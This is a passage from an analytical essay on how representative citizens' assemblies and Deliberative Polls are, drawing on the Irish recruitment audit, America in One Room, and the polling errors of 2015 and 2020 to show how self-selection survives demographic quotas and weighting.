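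Excluding campaigners removes some of the most committed people on both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that equal numbers are removed from each side or that the opinions of those who remain are balanced.

### Friends of the recruiter

Some members left the Irish assembly after its meetings on climate change, one of the subjects it took up after abortion. Red C recruited 13 replacements in December 2017 and January 2018, and they joined for a weekend in January on how Ireland should hold referendums. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process* reports that the assembly's secretariat afterwards made random checks on how the new members had been found and discovered one who had been recruited by phone. An audit found six more. A single recruiter had found all seven through friends and family, although the rules allowed only cold calls at the door.

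The assembly's demographic make-up did not reveal this. RTÉ's *Citizens' Assembly agreed with recruiters' pay rise* records that three of the seven came from Cork, two from Dublin, and one each from Wexford and Louth, so they weren't clustered in one place. A recruiter can fill demographic quotas with acquaintances as well as strangers. RTÉ also reports that the assembly had agreed to higher pay for recruiters because the search was late and complicated, which suggests strong pressure to fill the seats.

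There is no evidence that the seven leaned in any direction. But friends tend to resemble each other, so seven people from one circle bring less variety than seven strangers. The effect on the whole assembly was probably small. Even if all seven always voted together, the standard deviation of a 99-member vote on an evenly divided question would rise only from five percentage points to six.

The chair, Mary Laffoy, ruled that the majority view could not be determined on four questions where the vote was close. On one of them, 51% had favoured spreading voting over several days, and on another, 52% had supported a ranked ballot for referendums with more than two options. If 80 people had voted, these majorities would have been about two and four votes, so removing seven votes could have reversed either. The weekend's other decisions stood because their margins were wide enough.

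The seven joined months after the abortion votes, but the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* shows how quickly doubts spread to the earlier work. By the time the assembly disclosed the problem, Red C had already audited its recruitment back to the beginning and called the incident isolated. Red C was checking its own work, but the assembly published the audit and its appendices for others to examine.

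## Deliberative Polls: comparing participants with those who stayed away

Deliberative Polls collect much of the data that the Canadian and Irish assemblies lacked. The polls' organisers question people before showing them any information, and they also have answers from people who never attend.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, is the main advocate of Deliberative Polls. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A random sample first answers an ordinary opinion poll. Participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, with briefing materials checked by an advisory committee whose members hold differing views. They discuss the issues in randomly assigned small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end they answer the same questionnaire again in private. They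 don't vote or try to agree on recommendations, so the result is a set of individual opinions. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending.

Just before Tomorrow's Europe, a Europe-wide Deliberative Poll, Fishkin and Luskin explained in *The Academic debate* how they check the sample. They compare the characteristics, knowledge and pre-deliberation views of the people who attend with those of the people who gave the first interview but stayed away. If someone who dislikes the European Union refuses to travel, the interviewer has still recorded his opinion, which a comparison with a census could not reveal.

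### What the comparison can detect

Let a be the share of interviewees who attend, P the average opinion among them, and N the average among those who stay away. Let I be the average of all interviewees and μ that of the public. Since I = aP + (1 − a)N,

$$P-\mu = (1-a)(P-N) + (I-\mu)$$

The left side is the difference between the participants and the public. Organisers can calculate the first term on the right. For example, if 30% of interviewees attend, and 62% of those who attend support a measure compared with 52% of those who stay away, support is seven points higher among participants than among all interviewees.

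The second term is the difference between the interviewees and the public, and organisers can't calculate it because they have no answers from people who refused the first interview. If those people are unusually distrustful of politics, the participants and the stay-aways will both be more trusting than the public, and comparing the two groups won't show this.

A high attendance rate limits the first term. Jacquet reports a rate of 20% for Deliberative Polls, which means participants could in theory differ from all interviewees by up to 80 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters, Redman, Spada and Peixoto mention a Japanese Deliberative Poll on federalism with a rate of 88%. If that is the share of interviewees who attended, the difference couldn't exceed 12 points.

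As with the French climate convention, the rate depends on whom the organisers count. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out that the rate for Britain's 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit was 55% counting everyone who expressed interest, but 23% counting only those who agreed to enter the pool.

In remarks published by openDemocracy, Luskin described the participants in a Europe-wide poll as "a true random sample of all of Europe". That fairly describes the people organisers invite by lot, but it applies to those who attended only if the people who declined were no different.

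### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. All but three finished the exit survey. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them and a control group of 844 from AmeriSpeak, its standing survey panel, which it builds by probability sampling. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, the organisers' page on the event, calls the participants "an accurate, representative sample of the entire American electorate".

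In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) compare the participants with the control group rather than with invitees who declined. The control group represents the whole sample, so the differences don't need to be rescaled by the attendance rate. But everyone in both groups had already joined a survey panel, so neither group includes people who avoid surveys.

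| Before deliberation | Participants compared with control group | Significant at |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 11 points lower | 1% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 6 points higher | 5% |
| White | 8 points lower | 1% |
| Homeowners | 9 points lower | 1% |
| Republicans | 5 points lower | 10% |
| Democrats | 3 points higher | not significant |
| Policy score (0 = most liberal, 10 = most conservative) | 0.33 lower | 5% |

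The policy score averages each person's answers to 26 proposals on which the two parties were furthest apart. Fishkin's team reversed the scale on some proposals so that a higher number always means a more conservative answer.

The British and French panels were also short of people with little schooling. The shortage of white people and homeowners is less common, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether the participants or the control group were closer to the electorate. But the control group is a credible benchmark on party support. A year later, its members preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 points, close to the actual result, and 86% intended to vote, almost exactly the turnout among registered voters.

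Participants and those who stayed away showed less sign of differing in knowledge or temperament. Fishkin and colleagues found significant differences on two of seven questions about general political knowledge. If they used the 5% threshold and the answers were unrelated, two or more significant differences would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so the groups may have differed a little in what they knew. The groups gave nearly identical answers on whether people who strongly disagree with them "have good reasons" or are "thinking clearly". That is reassuring, since an invitation to argue politics with strangers could easily have attracted unusually tolerant people.

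The main comparison doesn't include past voting, volunteering or membership of associations, so it says little about civic engagement before the weekend.

### A significant difference that was small

The participants were significantly more liberal than the control group, but a significant gap can still be small. The significance level gives a rough idea of its size. For an ordinary, unweighted comparison of two averages, the test statistic is

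$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}$$

where d is the difference in standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. A result that is significant at 5% but not at 1% has a t between about 1.96 and 2.58. With 523 participants and 844 controls, d must then be between 0.11 and 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve, a participant picked at random would be more liberal than a control member picked at random about 53 or 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no lean.

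With 40 participants instead of 523, the same difference would give a t below 1, and nobody would have noticed it.

Over the weekend, the participants' average score moved 1.17 points to the left on immigration, 1.00 to the left on foreign policy, and 0.53 to the right on the economy. The lean of 0.33 is smaller than any of these shifts but slightly larger than the net movement across all five areas, which was 0.27 points to the left because the changes partly cancelled out.

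A rough estimate suggests that a party quota would have removed only about half of the lean. On the polarised immigration and environment proposals, Republicans and Democrats started about four points apart on average. If that held for the whole score, and independents were halfway between, the difference in party shares would account for about 0.16 of the 0.33. The rest would come from participants being a little more liberal than control members of the same party. The quota would still have worked better than in the British simulation, where party was a poor substitute for climate concern.

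The shortage of Republicans probably changed few of the poll's conclusions. If five more in every hundred participants had been Republicans, and they had answered like the Republicans who came, support for any proposal would have shifted by at most five points. According to the executive summary of *America in One Room*, support for a federal minimum wage of 15 dollars fell from 54% to 39%. A five-point shift could have erased the initial majority, but final support would still have been below 50%. Support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 45% to 25% overall, and from 79% to 40% among Republicans. The additional Republicans would have raised the final overall figure by at most two points.

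### Why the participants voted differently a year later

The lean matters more for the poll's most striking result, which concerns voting intentions. In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants who answered a follow-up survey intended to vote for Biden and 31.3% for Trump. Biden's lead of 28.2 points was 24 points wider than in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", in which deliberation led people to follow the campaign, learn more about politics and think their own opinions worth hearing.

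They show that drop-out can't explain the result, since the differences between the two groups were stable across surveys. But the groups differed from the start. The share of Democrats was three points higher among participants and the share of Republicans five points lower, which by itself could widen Biden's margin by about eight points, a third of the 24 points.

A statistical model deals with much of this objection. Fishkin's team used the control group to estimate how people's votes related to their 2019 characteristics, including party, policy score and opinions of both candidates. They then used these estimates to predict how each participant would vote. The predictions were about right on average for most participants, but those with policy scores between 3 and 5, slightly left of centre, were more likely to choose Biden than the model predicted. The starting lean, as far as the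 questionnaire measured it, can't explain this difference.

But the control group had agreed only to answer questions, while the participants had agreed to travel to Dallas and spend a weekend discussing politics. People willing to do that may have been more inclined to become engaged than others with the same party and opinions. The similar answers about opponents make this less likely, but ruling it out would require choosing participants at random from people who had all agreed to travel.

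### Several hundred people or forty

Fishkin argues that a panel should be large enough for researchers to test statistically both how representative it is and how its opinions change. America in One Room supports him, even though the check found a lean. On a question that divides people evenly, a comparison of 523 participants with 844 controls would detect a ten-point lean about 95% of the time. With 40 participants, it would detect one only about a quarter of the time.

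The median deliberative panel in the OECD's database has 40 members, and three quarters have fewer than 78, according to Spada and Peixoto. They calculate that if 60% of the public supports a policy, support in random groups of 40 will usually be between 45% and 75%. About one such group in eight would start without a majority for the policy. Robert Dahl, the political theorist who first proposed such panels, had in mind about a thousand people.

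Spada and Peixoto agree with Fishkin that small panels are poor samples, but they don't think adding members solves the problem, because the median acceptance rate in the database is only 4% and any self-selection would remain. Compulsory attendance, which Pech and Pisani-Ferry considered, might not remove it either. Spada and Peixoto cite research showing that American juries, where service is mandatory, often have too many white, older and educated members.

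They also distinguish a panel's opinions at the start from its opinions at the end. Once members talk to each other, their answers are no longer independent. A persuasive member or a bad moderator can move a whole group, and adding people to that group doesn't average out the effect. If m separate panels have k members each, the standard formula for the variance of their combined average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}$$

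Here τ is the typical size of the effects specific to one group, and σ is the spread of opinion among individuals. If τ is 5 percentage points and σ is 50 (its value for an evenly divided yes-or-no question), the standard deviation is 9.4 points for one panel of 40, 5.6 for one panel of 400, and 3.0 for ten separate panels of 40. Spada and Peixoto therefore recommend drawing one large sample and dividing it at random into several panels that deliberate independently.

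Spada and Peixoto don't know of anyone who has done this, but a Deliberative Poll comes fairly close. The participants in Dallas stayed in the same small groups all weekend. With about 13 people in each, there must have been around 40 groups, so a dominant speaker in one could affect only a small part of the final result. The groups weren't independent, though, because they all read the same briefing and heard the same experts. A slanted briefing would have affected all of them, however many there were. Spada and Peixoto leave open whether a very large Deliberative Poll would be enough.

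Fixed questionnaires make it easy to combine the groups' answers, whereas proposals written separately by ten citizens' assemblies are much harder to combine. The questionnaire method therefore handles chance and group effects best, but it gives participants less say over what they are deciding.

Analysts can also correct a lean in a Deliberative Poll by weighting the questionnaire answers, as they would in any survey. This avoids Spada and Peixoto's objection that nobody can fairly correct a lean by giving some panel members more votes than others. In Dallas, counting each Republican's answers slightly more would have corrected the totals for party, but it couldn't have supplied the arguments that missing Republicans might have made in the small groups.

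### Would a supermajority make up for a small panel?

Kyle Redman, who designs and runs panels, defends small ones by noting that his require 80% support for a proposal. He reasons that such a panel could be almost 30 points too favourable and a majority of the public would still support the proposal. Spada and Peixoto reply that pressure for consensus can produce shallow agreements that favour the status quo, and that a panel's membership affects how its members change their minds as well as what they think at the start.

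The rule also makes it hard for a skewed panel to adopt something unpopular, but easy for one to block something popular. In France, an 80% rule would have stopped the climate convention's unpopular motorway speed limit, but also the end-of-life convention's endorsement of active assistance in dying, which was popular. The same rule wouldn't have stopped British Columbia's proposal, which then failed at the referendum.

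Redman and his critics end up closer to agreement than they began. He accepts that panels are "broadly representative – just not statistically representative", and they say that organisers should justify their choice of members on political grounds. For example, a town whose usual consultations never reach young people can give them extra seats and explain why.

However, organisers who admit that their panel leans may make the process seem less legitimate. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* presents a survey experiment with 1,308 people. Involving a panel made a decision-making process seem considerably more legitimate, but even minor biases in the panel's composition substantially reduced this gain, and larger ones could eliminate it. Organisers therefore have a reason to make vague claims instead of publishing a comparison of opinions.

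### Keeping organised groups out

Neither side wants to give up random selection. In *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, the 2023 blog post that grew into their article, Peixoto and Spada defend random selection as a fair way of excluding people. Their example is an online forum that the White House held early in Barack Obama's presidency. More than 92,000 people posted questions, and visitors cast about 3.6 million votes on which he should answer. In the budget section, seven of the ten most popular questions were about legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that lobbies for it. Random selection would have brought in few of the campaigners.

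This is a good argument and doesn't require a panel to match public opinion, but it too depends on the acceptance rate. Suppose that campaigners are 1% of the public, an organiser invites 10,000 people at random, and every invited campaigner accepts. The pool then includes about 100 campaigners. If 4% of everyone else accepts, 396 other people join the pool and campaigners make up about 20% of it. If 20% of everyone else accepts, campaigners make up about 5%.

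Unlike an open meeting, the lottery still limits how many campaigners can attend, because those who aren't invited can't come. But when only 4% of invitees accept, a determined group's share of the pool can be about 20 times its share of the population. Demographic quotas would do little to correct this if the group's members came from every age group and region.

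## Opinion surveys that matched the census and missed votes and volunteering

Even a Deliberative Poll provides no information about people who refuse the first interview. Opinion surveys have the same gap, but their results can sometimes be checked against outside records. Election results include everyone who voted, even people who hang up on pollsters, and official statistics provide a similar check on how many people volunteer. Panels almost never get such a check, so survey failures are some of the best evidence of what a demographic match can miss.

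### How weighting works

Many survey companies use quotas while they collect answers, as panel organisers do when they fill seats. Afterwards they apply weights, which make some respondents count for more than others. If a group makes up a share W_g of the population and s_g of the respondents, each of its members gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{W_g}{s_g}$$

In Pew Research Center's *Survey Comparisons and Benchmarks* (2012), for instance, 39% of the people who answered a telephone survey were college graduates, compared with 28% of American adults. To correct this, researchers would give each graduate a weight of 0.28/0.39, or about 0.72, and everyone else a weight of about 1.18. They often use raking to match several characteristics, adjusting the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, and repeating the cycle until all of them fit.

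If ȳ_g is the average answer among respondents in group g, the weighted result of the survey is

$$\sum_g W_g\,\bar y_g$$

Weighting corrects the group shares, but each group average ȳ_g still comes only from people who answered. Graduates who hung up don't affect the graduate average, however much weight the other graduates get. A panel with perfect quotas on the same groups has the same expected result, so weighting leaves the same bias that the covariance formula gives for quotas.

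### Britain in 2015

The final polls before the British general election of May 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour on 34% each, on average. The Conservatives won 37.8% of the vote in Great Britain and Labour 31.2%. None of the nine British Polling Council companies had shown a Conservative lead of more than one point. The Council and the Market Research Society set up an independent inquiry, which obtained raw data from all nine. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* that the main cause of the error was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives.

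All nine companies set demographic targets, typically on age, sex, region, social grade and working status. Most also weighted by party identification or by how people said they had voted in 2010. The inquiry recalculated the published figures and found no significant mistakes in the arithmetic or in the census targets.

A little self-selection can produce an error of this size. Labour voters had to be only about 1.2 times as likely as Conservative voters to end up in a weighted sample. On a panel of 40, the same error would have left the Conservatives about one and a half seats short, which nobody would have noticed. In Jersey, by comparison, people concerned about the climate were eight or nine times as willing as others to register for the assembly.

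Two other explanations were popular after the election. One was late swing, meaning that the polls were right when they were taken but voters then changed their minds. The inquiry could test this because several companies had asked the same people after the election how they had voted. If there had been a late swing, their new answers should have shown a clear Conservative lead. In the five usable surveys, the Conservative position improved by an average of 1.8 points, or by only 0.6 when larger surveys counted for more. Sturgis and colleagues weighted these results to allow for people who didn't answer the second time. They conclude that late swing explains at most about one point of the error on the lead.

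The other explanation was that "shy Tories" had lied about their intentions. If they lied before the election and told the truth afterwards, their answers would look like a late swing, and the same surveys count against it. Two face-to-face surveys carried out after the election, the British Election Study and the British Social Attitudes survey, count against the possibility that they lied both times, because they found Conservative leads of seven and six points. People would have had to hide their vote on a website and then admit it to an interviewer in person, but research on surveys usually finds that people are more candid when no interviewer is present. This argument is circumstantial, as the inquiry acknowledges, but it is hard to think of a version of the shy-Tory theory that fits both sets of surveys.

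Turnout did not explain the error either. When the inquiry counted only people who later said they had voted, the companies' estimates ranged from a Labour lead of 2.1 points to a Conservative lead of 0.5, no better than their published figures.

Ruling out other explanations is a weak way to establish a cause, so the inquiry also looked for direct evidence. The clearest came from postal voters. In the polls that identified them, they made up 21% of the weighted sample, almost exactly their true share of 20.9%. These polls had them evenly split between the two parties, at 35% each, but in the British Election Study they favoured the Conservatives by 45% to 29%. The polls apparently included the right proportion of postal voters, but not a politically representative group of them. If the Election Study was right, this difference accounts for about three points of the polls' error on the lead.

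The polls also differed from the two face-to-face surveys within age groups, especially among people aged 45 to 64, and from the actual results within regions.

The face-to-face surveys did better partly because their interviewers kept going back. The surveys started from addresses drawn at random, allowed no substitutes, and eventually interviewed 56% of those selected for the Election Study and 51% for the Social Attitudes survey. Sturgis and colleagues looked at what would have happened if the interviewers had stopped after one visit. With the usual demographic weights, the first people to answer in the Social Attitudes survey gave Labour an eight-point lead, whereas the full sample gave the Conservatives a six-point lead. The difference was smaller in the Election Study, where the Conservatives led by one to three points among the first people to answer and by seven in the full sample.

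The inquiry uses this comparison to illustrate how quota samples can fail, not to prove what happened in the 2015 polls. The comparison is still useful for panels, because an organiser who sends one letter and draws from those who reply is relying on the equivalent of people interviewed on the first visit. People who took more effort to reach did vote differently, which also supports the 2026 proposal to use reluctant respondents as a guide to people who never respond.

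In the three polls that recorded exact ages, the over-65s also included too many people under 70 and nobody over 89. This made almost no difference to the polls' estimates of the Conservative lead, because the lead was 21 points among people over 74 and 22 points among those between 65 and 74.

Nearly all the polls had too many people who said they had voted in 2010, especially among the young. SurveyMonkey's sample may have been the most skewed towards politically engaged people, since only 10% had little or no interest in politics, compared with 41% in the Election Study. Yet it was the only published poll to get the Conservative lead right, partly by luck, because it underestimated both parties by three or four points. We can't tell which party a sample will favour from its excess of engaged people.

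Sturgis and colleagues recommend that pollsters look for new weighting variables, but they expect finding a better mix of people within the existing groups to help more. They reason that polling companies would probably already be using an obvious missing variable if one existed.

### The United States in 2020 and 2024

In 2016, few American state polls weighted by education, an obvious omission since graduates favoured Hillary Clinton and were more likely than other people to answer. By 2020 most polling companies had corrected this. Of the 317 late state polls whose weighting methods are known, 92% took account of education.

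Polling error still grew in 2020. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 2,800 polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). In the last two weeks of the campaign, polls overstated Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. The national error was the largest in 40 years.

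Late decisions can't explain this, because only about 4% of respondents in state polls failed to name one of the two candidates. Embarrassment about supporting Trump is also a poor explanation. In races for senator and governor, where he wasn't a candidate, the polls were even more favourable to the Democrats, by six points on average. Turnout records showed that Biden and Trump supporters who said they would vote were equally likely to do so.

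To test whether the demographic weights were at fault, the task force reweighted 19 telephone polls so that each matched the certified vote. If the polls had included too many young people or graduates, the new weights would have cut those groups sharply. Instead, the demographic make-up hardly changed, while the share of Republicans, or of people who had voted for Trump in 2016, rose by several points and the share of Democrats fell.

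Clinton and colleagues warn against concluding that the polls simply had too few Republicans and that a party quota would have fixed them. Polls that weighted by party and past vote were no more accurate than the rest, and an analyst can't tell from reweighting whether a sample had too few Republicans or unusual ones. Suppose that half of all voters are Republicans and 94% of them back Trump. If only 90% of the Republicans who answer a poll back him, the poll will overstate Biden's margin by four points even if it has the right share of Republicans. An analyst who reweighted the poll to match the election result would then increase that share, although it was already correct.

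The task force couldn't establish which of these happened, since nobody knows how the people who refused to answer voted. It considers a shortage of loyal Trump supporters plausible because he had told them that polls were fake, so refusing a pollster could have become a political act. If so, people refused because of their opinions, and no set of demographic groups could have corrected for that. The Belgians who declined panel invitations because they saw politics as a game played by elites may be similar.

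New voters may also explain part of the error. In the Wisconsin poll that the task force examined, 12% of respondents had not voted in 2016, but according to voter files such people made up between a quarter and a third of the electorate. The new voters in the poll favoured Biden by 37 points, while a rough estimate based on changes in the vote totals puts his lead among all new voters at ten points. This suggests that the polls missed many people whom Trump had brought into politics.

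Four years later the polls did better. AAPOR's *2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* calls 2024 a good year for public polling. An early count in 538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) put the average miss in competitive states at 2.94 points, the lowest for at least 25 years. But state polls again understated Trump's margin, by 2.7 points compared with 4.2 points previously, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024).

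AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) identifies three groups that the polls measured badly. Republicans in Republican-leaning areas answered less often than Democrats in the same places. A regional quota wouldn't correct that, because it would still fill a conservative county's seats with too many Democrats. The polls also overstated Hispanic voters' support for Kamala Harris, which is an error in measuring opinion within a demographic group. For people who hadn't voted in 2020, the polls got the political leaning right but underestimated how many would vote.

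### People who volunteer also answer surveys

Researchers can use election results to check only what a survey finds about voting, but in the United States they can check its findings on civic engagement against large government surveys. According to Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys*, the response rate of a typical Pew telephone survey had fallen from 36% in 1997 to 9% by 2012. Pew therefore compared its results with those of government surveys, which had response rates of 75% or more.

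The first two columns of figures below come from MediaPost's *Polling Accuracy Difficult*, which reprints Pew's comparison. The last column, calculated as for the French climate convention, shows how likely people in each category were to answer Pew's survey, divided by how likely everyone else was. This assumes that both surveys recorded the truth.

| | Pew's survey | Government surveys | Implied ratio |
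|---|---|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Owned their home | 63% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Married | 50% | 54% | 0.9 |
| Talked with neighbours in the past week | 58% | 41% | 2.0 |
| Volunteered for an organisation in the past year | 55% | 27% | 3.3 |
| Contacted a public official in the past year | 31% | 10% | 4.0 |

The survey matched the public well on age, sex, race and home ownership, but it had twice the public's share of volunteers and three times its share of people who had contacted an official. The surplus of graduates is too small to explain this. An extra 11 points of graduates could account for at most 11 points of the 28-point gap in volunteering, and only if every graduate volunteered and nobody else did.

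Differences between the questionnaires might explain some of it, since people may remember more volunteering, or exaggerate it, when the setting or wording changes. *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* (Abraham, Helms and Presser, 2009) uses a design that avoids this problem. The American Time Use Survey recruits its sample from households that already took part in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that includes questions on volunteering. The researchers therefore had answers to the same question from people who later completed the time-use survey and from people who didn't.

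People who completed the second survey had reported much more volunteering in the first than those who didn't. The difference recurred within demographic and other subgroups, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that conventional weighting can't remove the bias. This is nearly a direct observation of the within-group covariance between responding and volunteering, which quotas don't correct. Both groups had answered the first survey, so the comparison leaves out people who refuse all surveys, and the real gap could be wider.

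A likely reason is that volunteering and answering a survey both take time and offer no immediate personal benefit. One possible remedy is to weight on measures of how connected people are to those around them. Amaya (2015) tested an additional weighting adjustment in *Enhancing the Understanding of the Relationship Between Social Integration and Nonresponse*. It reduced the bias in most cases, but the improvements were small and most of the bias remained.

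Even a large surplus of volunteers may do little harm to a survey's other results. Abraham and colleagues found that it generally didn't distort conclusions about which kinds of people volunteer, and MarketingCharts reports that in Pew's study it had little effect on other estimates. Suppose that a sample has the right opinions among volunteers and among non-volunteers, and only the wrong mix of the two. The error in its overall result is then

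$$(v_s - v_p)\,(o_v - o_n)$$

where v_s and v_p are the shares of volunteers in the sample and the public, and o_v and o_n are the levels of support for a measure among volunteers and non-volunteers. With Pew's surplus of 28 points and a ten-point difference in opinion, the error is 2.8 points, or about one seat in 40. It would matter much more on a question such as whether charities should take over a public service, where volunteers might well think differently.

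### What political variables add

If a sample still leans politically after demographic weighting, the obvious remedy is to weight on politics too. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested this in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, using samples of people who had signed up to answer questionnaires. They weighted some samples on demographic variables alone, and others also on political variables such as party affiliation and voter registration. They tried raking, matching and propensity weighting. Matching picks respondents who resemble the members of a better reference sample, and propensity weighting gives more weight to the kinds of people who seldom join.

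For each method, the Pew Research Center team measured the error on 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, covering subjects such as civic and political engagement, technology and personal finances. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of technique, and adding political variables helped. Before weighting, the estimates were wrong by an average of 8.4 points. No procedure brought that below six, so even the best one removed less than a third of the error. Some of the remaining error may come from the benchmarks, which are themselves survey estimates, but an average of six points is too large to come mainly from them.

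Pew Research Center cites two earlier studies of opt-in samples in which demographic weights often reduced the bias only slightly and sometimes increased it. The age quota in the earlier example of a hypothetical country also increased the bias.

The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt-In Samples* (2023) reports the same problem five years later. After demographic weighting, the company's opt-in sample still differed from a Pew benchmark survey in volunteering and party affiliation. The source is a set of company presentation slides, which are usually weak evidence, but a firm that sells surveys has no incentive to invent this fault.

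### Where surveys do well

Pollsters can fairly reply that these examples were chosen because they were failures. Sturgis and colleagues compared final polls with the results of 212 elections in 45 countries and found an average error of 1.8 percentage points per party, and 2.3 points for parties with more than a fifth of the vote. Even in 2015, British polls were typically within 1.5 points of the results for the Liberal Democrats, UKIP and the Greens. Pew's telephone survey was almost exactly right on home ownership and voter registration, although only 9% of those sampled had answered.

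Like quotas, weights work when people's answers have little to do with why they agree to take a survey, as with home ownership, or when a weighting variable closely predicts those answers. Past vote is normally a powerful correction because most people vote for the same party at consecutive elections, but it failed in 2015 and 2020. Volunteering meets neither condition because it is closely tied to willingness to take surveys and no census characteristic predicts it well.

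Elections also give pollsters regular chances to correct their methods, as with the move to weighting by education after 2016. An organisation that asks what people think of a carbon tax or assisted dying seldom learns how wrong it was, so a good record on elections doesn't guarantee accuracy on such questions. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes a 2013 AAPOR task force, which found that non-probability samples had often performed well in electoral polling, but that the evidence for their accuracy was less clear in other fields.

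### From a few minutes to several days

Survey results don't automatically apply to panels, because a telephone survey takes a few minutes and a panel may take several weekends. The larger commitment gives people more reasons to refuse, but many of these, such as having other plans, have little to do with politics. If most refusals are of this sort, a panel with a 4% acceptance rate could be less politically skewed than a survey with a 9% response rate.

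However, deliberative panels seem likely to over-represent volunteers more than phone surveys do. If agreeing to a short phone call already selects for people who give their time to organisations, agreeing to give up several weekends should select for them more strongly. Members of British Columbia's assembly were unusually active in churches and community groups, which fits this expectation.

The polling errors show that a political lean can survive demographic matching, but they are poor evidence of which way a particular panel will lean. American polls in 2020 had too few Trump supporters and British climate assemblies have attracted too few Conservatives, so both underrepresented the right. But pollsters ask about many subjects, while most panels announce a single topic, which can itself attract or repel people. A panel on crime or immigration might attract too many people on the right.

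The time-use study suggests that an organiser could measure a panel's lean directly by inviting people who had recently answered a government survey that included a few questions on the panel's topic. The organiser would then know what those who declined thought, and could compare them with volunteers of the same age, sex and education. People who had refused the government survey would still be missing, but with a response rate of 75% they would be a quarter of those approached. When an organiser recruits by letter, the opinions of more than nine in ten of those invited often remain unknown.

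## Experiments on whether a panel's starting opinions matter

Deliberation can change people's opinions. Members of Climate Assembly UK grew more concerned about the climate, and members of the French climate convention revised their views on several measures. Advocates of panels can therefore argue that a lean in members' starting opinions matters little. But neither assembly was compared with a similar one whose members started with different opinions, so nobody knows whether such an assembly would have reached the same conclusions. Several experiments come closer to an answer by varying who sat together in discussion groups.

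### How much of a lean survives

Farrar, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?*, modelled a participant's final opinion roughly as follows:

$$O_i^1 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 O_i^0 + \beta_2 H_i$$

Here O⁰ is the participant's starting opinion, and H is the average starting opinion of the others in her group. β₀ covers whatever affects everyone alike, such as the briefing. β₁ measures how closely people's final opinions follow their own starting opinions, and β₂ measures how strongly the rest of the group influences them.

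Suppose that two panels get the same briefing and hear the same speakers, but their members start L points apart on average. If all the discussion groups are the same size, averaging the equation over each panel gives

$$\text{final gap} = (\beta_1 + \beta_2)\,L$$

The lean disappears if β₁ and β₂ add up to zero, stays the same size if they add up to 1, and grows if they add up to more than 1. Experiments on group composition mainly measure β₂. If β₂ is zero and β₁ is 0.6, a ten-point lean ends as a six-point lean, even though the groups didn't influence their members. Starting opinions can therefore still matter when an experiment finds that group composition makes no difference.

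America in One Room gives a rough idea of β₁. Republicans' support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country started 34 points above that of the participants as a whole and finished 15 points above it. A little under half of the difference therefore remained after a weekend of balanced briefing in mixed groups. The organisers highlight this question in their summary, so the share that remains on a typical question may well be higher.

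### Like-minded groups in Colorado

The best-known evidence that discussion can strengthen a group's initial leaning comes from an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, assembled small groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and the researchers compared people's opinions before and after.

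Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives more conservative. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the gap between the two cities widened and that opinions within each group became more alike. In the formula, β₁ and β₂ added up to more than 1.

But people met in their own cities, and there were no mixed groups for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from like-minded company and how much from discussing the subject at all. The sample was also small. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on discussion groups in Deliberative Polls, points out that one group discussing one issue may or may not polarise, however good its discussion, so researchers need to look at the pattern across many groups, issues and settings.

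Few groups on a panel that leans one way would be as one-sided as those in Colorado. If the earlier hypothetical panel, on which 66% of members support a measure, were divided at random into groups of ten, fewer than one group in 60 would consist entirely of supporters, and about one in ten would have nine or more supporters. Most members would meet at least a few opponents.

### Random groups in 25 American states

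Farrar's team ran a much larger test at three Deliberative Polls in 2004 and 2005. *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that 3,128 people from 25 states took part in 330 groups of 6 to 13. The researchers assigned participants and moderators to groups at random, so chance determined whether people ended up among allies or opponents.

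The first was a standard Deliberative Poll, except that participants also answered a survey halfway through the day, between a discussion of economics and one of national security.

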